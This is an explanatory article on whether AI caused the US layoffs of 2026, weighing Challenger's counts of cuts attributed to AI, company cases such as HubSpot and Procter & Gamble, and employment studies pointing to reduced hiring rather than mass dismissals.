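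HubSpot wants to finish most of its cuts in six months, while Procter & Gamble has until 2030. If 6% of Procter & Gamble's product-supply staff left each year and the company replaced none of them, that workforce would shrink by 22% in four years. The company could then reach its target without dismissing anyone. HubSpot can't rely on people leaving at that rate, so it has to pay severance.

A long timetable also lets a company change its mind if the technology disappoints. HubSpot has less time to do that, and would have to recruit and train new people if it found it had cut too many jobs.

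### What the Challenger figures count

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by industry and by the reason the employer gave.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, according to the latest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Technology companies announced 178,450 of them, more than any other industry. Across all industries, employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 cuts, according to *Human Resources Director*.

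The table shows how much the AI figure changes from month to month. The March figure comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the April and May figures come from CME Group (2026).

| 2026 | All US cuts | Technology cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,620 | 18,720 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 33,361 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,242 | 38,579 | 40% |
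| October | 43,994 | – | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 6,949 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 178,450 | 142,393 | 21% |

The number of job cuts linked to AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November. A few large announcements can cause such a jump, while AI and its use in offices could not have changed that much in a month. Procter & Gamble may account for most of the increase. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had 15,790 job cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Consumer products companies announced 16,807.

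If so, much of November's total is jobs that will disappear over several years, some without layoffs. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the monthly figures partly because Challenger does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. Employers may also cancel or reduce a cut after announcing it.

The yearly figures are less noisy but still hard to interpret. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, and that number rose 160% in a year, while all announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510.

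Much of that fall came from the federal government, which had made mass dismissals in 2025. Challenger's figure for government cuts fell 92% to 23,794, so it must have been around 300,000 the year before. Excluding government, total cuts still fell by more than a fifth. These figures count against Dorsey's prediction that most companies would follow Block within a year, although that year isn't quite over.

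Technology is an exception, with cuts up by about 25,000, or 16%. But cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000 across the economy, while cuts for all other reasons halved. Challenger's figures are consistent with two explanations. AI may really have been causing more layoffs while other causes faded, or employers may have been giving AI as the reason for cuts they would have called restructuring in 2025.

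AI can also be the leading reason for layoffs even when there are few of them. In July, it ranked first for the fifth month in a row, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), but total cuts that month were the lowest in two years.

In *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, a running list last updated in October 2026, Duarte (2025) reports more than 170,000 people affected in 2026, compared with Challenger's total of about 120,000 at the end of September. Duarte looked for company disclosures, earnings calls and news reports that named AI or automation as a driver, and may have included jobs outside the US. The site that publishes the list promotes AI courses, so it also benefits from readers' worries about their jobs.

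### How HubSpot could be counted

HubSpot's cuts could be classed under either AI or restructuring. The company said it was reorganising around AI, but that savings from AI had not driven the cuts. They would count as AI cuts if that category includes any cut made as part of an AI strategy, but as restructuring if it includes only jobs that AI made unnecessary. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for November lists restructuring separately, as one of the main reasons for job cuts.

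How Challenger classified HubSpot's 660 job cuts makes a large difference to the October total for AI. If it entered them all under AI, HubSpot accounts for 52% of the 1,265 US cuts attributed to AI that month. If it entered them under restructuring, moving them to AI would raise that total to 1,925. It isn't clear which category Challenger used, or whether it counted HubSpot's jobs outside the US.

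The cuts could even be counted under a third heading, market and economic conditions, because HubSpot's sales were slowing. Employers cited such conditions for 25,107 US job cuts in November, more than for any other reason. But AI was partly responsible for HubSpot's slowdown, and a count of stated reasons has no category that fits this well.

HubSpot's 660 job cuts are less than half a percent of the year's total attributed to AI, so including them hardly changes that total. The choice matters more for much larger layoffs, such as Block's 4,000 job cuts, which could all be counted because Dorsey attributed them to AI, even if half of them reversed earlier hiring.

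The AI figure can also be too low. If Salesforce doesn't replace a support worker who resigns, it has no layoff to announce. A publisher that loses readers to AI summaries may blame falling revenue for its layoffs. The total from adding up announcements is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of jobs that AI has eliminated.

### What employment data show

Studies of employment records don't rely on what companies say. They compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't, or current employment with an earlier trend. So far, they have found stronger signs that AI is reducing hiring than that it is causing mass layoffs.

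#### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the findings of a November 2026 report on white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

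The researchers traced the gap of 1.5 million to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A company with 1,000 employees might lose 100 in a normal year to retirement and other jobs. If it hires only 80, it shrinks by 2% without any layoffs for Challenger to count. Employers have attributed 214,218 announced cuts to AI since 2023. Even if all of those were white-collar jobs that really disappeared, they would account for only a seventh of the gap.

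The size of the gap depends on the trend line. If the researchers' projection of white-collar employment were 2% lower, the gap would shrink by about 670,000, or nearly half. Comparing employment with a trend also doesn't show what caused the gap. The researchers said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might have contributed.

They found somewhat more specific evidence in job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. Interest rates alone don't readily explain why the share would fall mainly in industries that use AI. But the drop is modest, and these industries may differ from others in many ways.

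Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. A group with that purpose has reason to treat AI as a serious threat to jobs, which makes the researchers' caution about the cause more persuasive. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in its subtitle for the report, writing that AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

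#### Young workers

The best-known study of payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), also found the effect among beginners. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age and compare occupations by how easily AI could do the work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to the least exposed, with no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

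The economists also allowed for changes that affected a whole company at once. If a firm stopped hiring because its sales were weak, for example, that should have affected young people in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. The study therefore separates the effect of AI from an ordinary slowdown better than a simple trend does. But it can't fully rule out causes that affect only certain jobs, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many programmers.

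A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compared new graduates by how exposed their college subjects were to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. Palmer reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (2026) that this was as hard as graduating into a major recession, especially for graduates in computer science and related subjects.

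The effect on those graduates is large, but the figures cover the start of their careers, so they don't show whether the graduates catch up later. As in the payroll study, the effect is also hard to attribute to AI alone, because computer science graduates depend heavily on technology companies, which had other reasons to hire fewer people.

#### Whole occupations

Studies of the whole workforce have found less effect from AI. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale compared how fast the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. It found no clear sign that AI had disrupted employment. This method can detect many workers moving between occupations, but not a company reducing its number of experienced programmers or delaying the hiring of beginners.

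*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measures exposure to AI from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, while most earlier studies relied on estimates of what AI could do in theory. It then compares changes in pay and employment after 2023 in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations.

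This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose pay growth slows from 3% to 1% in occupations that use AI heavily and from 3% to 2% in the others. The slowdown in the second group suggests that pay growth would have fallen by one percentage point anyway, so the other point is the estimated effect of AI. This is valid only if pay growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

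Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the high-exposure occupations. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. They concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI through lower pay growth instead of job cuts. Edlich and Slok estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

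This is some of the best evidence against the idea that AI was already causing mass layoffs by 2025. But Claude's users aren't typical of all workers, and heavy use by individuals doesn't mean their employers have redesigned jobs around AI. The data also end before the layoffs at Block, Atlassian, Snap, Elastic and HubSpot.

The results for young workers and for whole occupations can both be right. In an occupation of 100,000 people, perhaps 8,000 are aged 22 to 25. If AI reduces their number by 13%, the occupation loses 1,040 jobs, or about 1%. A study of the whole occupation could easily miss a change that small, but the 13% drop would matter a lot to someone looking for a first job.

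These studies cannot show why one company cut its staff, but they suggest that HubSpot's cut was not a typical effect of AI, at least up to 2025. HubSpot was still expanding in 2025 and then dismissed existing employees, whereas the clearest national evidence is that companies hired fewer people. The hiring restraint HubSpot reported in the third quarter of 2026 is closer to the national pattern than its 660 job cuts.

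### The dispute over AI washing

Some people suspect widespread AI washing, in which companies credit AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. Executives have a motive to do this, since crediting AI makes them look more modern and less careless than admitting they over-hired. The rise in Block's shares gave other companies another reason to credit AI. Several of the companies also had ordinary reasons to cut spending, as Snap was losing money and Block had grown very fast during the pandemic.

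US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and employers announced far fewer cuts than in 2025. If AI were replacing workers on the scale that some chief executives describe, total layoffs would probably have risen. Human Resources Director reports that labour data do not yet show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

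A low unemployment rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people who can't get an office job may take a worse-paid one elsewhere, as some of the graduates in the Census Bureau's study did, and still count as employed. Employers' hiring plans rose 36% in 2026, but about 72% of the planned jobs were seasonal.

The opposing argument is that a company that needs less work from people will eventually employ fewer of them. Salesforce and HubSpot both reported that AI resolves about half or more of their support enquiries. The national studies may not show the effect on jobs yet, because much of their data comes from 2025 or earlier. The effect may also be concentrated in a few places. CFi.CN reports that research has not found mass unemployment, but has found relatively more layoffs among large companies that adopt AI.

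Companies also have reasons to hide AI's part in a layoff. Customers may dislike it, remaining staff may refuse to help automate their own work, and a software company that charges per user may frighten its investors. Rangan's denial may therefore understate how much AI is replacing HubSpot's staff, and Challenger's figures could be too low.

A company that dismisses 100 people to pay for computing has cut those jobs because of AI, even if no AI can do their work. Both sides often overlook this possibility and consider only AI washing and substitution. Commenting on the April figures, Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that the money for the jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves, according to CME Group. Cutting jobs to pay for AI describes Atlassian well, and probably part of what happened at HubSpot, where the cost of delivering its software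 was rising much faster than revenue.

But this argument makes it too easy to blame AI. Almost every software company was spending more on AI in 2026, and money saved through layoffs cannot be traced to a particular expense. Nearly any cut in the industry would therefore count as an AI layoff, including those a company would have made anyway to raise its profits. The argument is convincing only if the company can show that its AI spending rose by about as much as the cuts saved, and that it could not easily have paid for the increase in another way. HubSpot would struggle to meet the second condition because it spent almost $1 billion on its own shares in nine months.

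A more demanding test is whether a company can say which tasks have changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes. Salesforce did so, and gave the number of support staff before and after. Elastic mentioned "some areas", and Block described a new way of running the whole company. In articles published in April 2026, HubSpot named plenty of work that AI was doing, but it did not connect any of that work to its October job cuts.

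On this evidence, AI did replace workers at Salesforce and probably did so at some of the other companies, but replacement explains far fewer of the 2026 layoffs than the 142,393 attributed to AI. Reallocation, expectations about future AI and ordinary cost-cutting probably account for most of the rest, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much each contributed. HubSpot, like Atlassian and Elastic, changed direction because of AI and chose to fund the change partly by cutting jobs.
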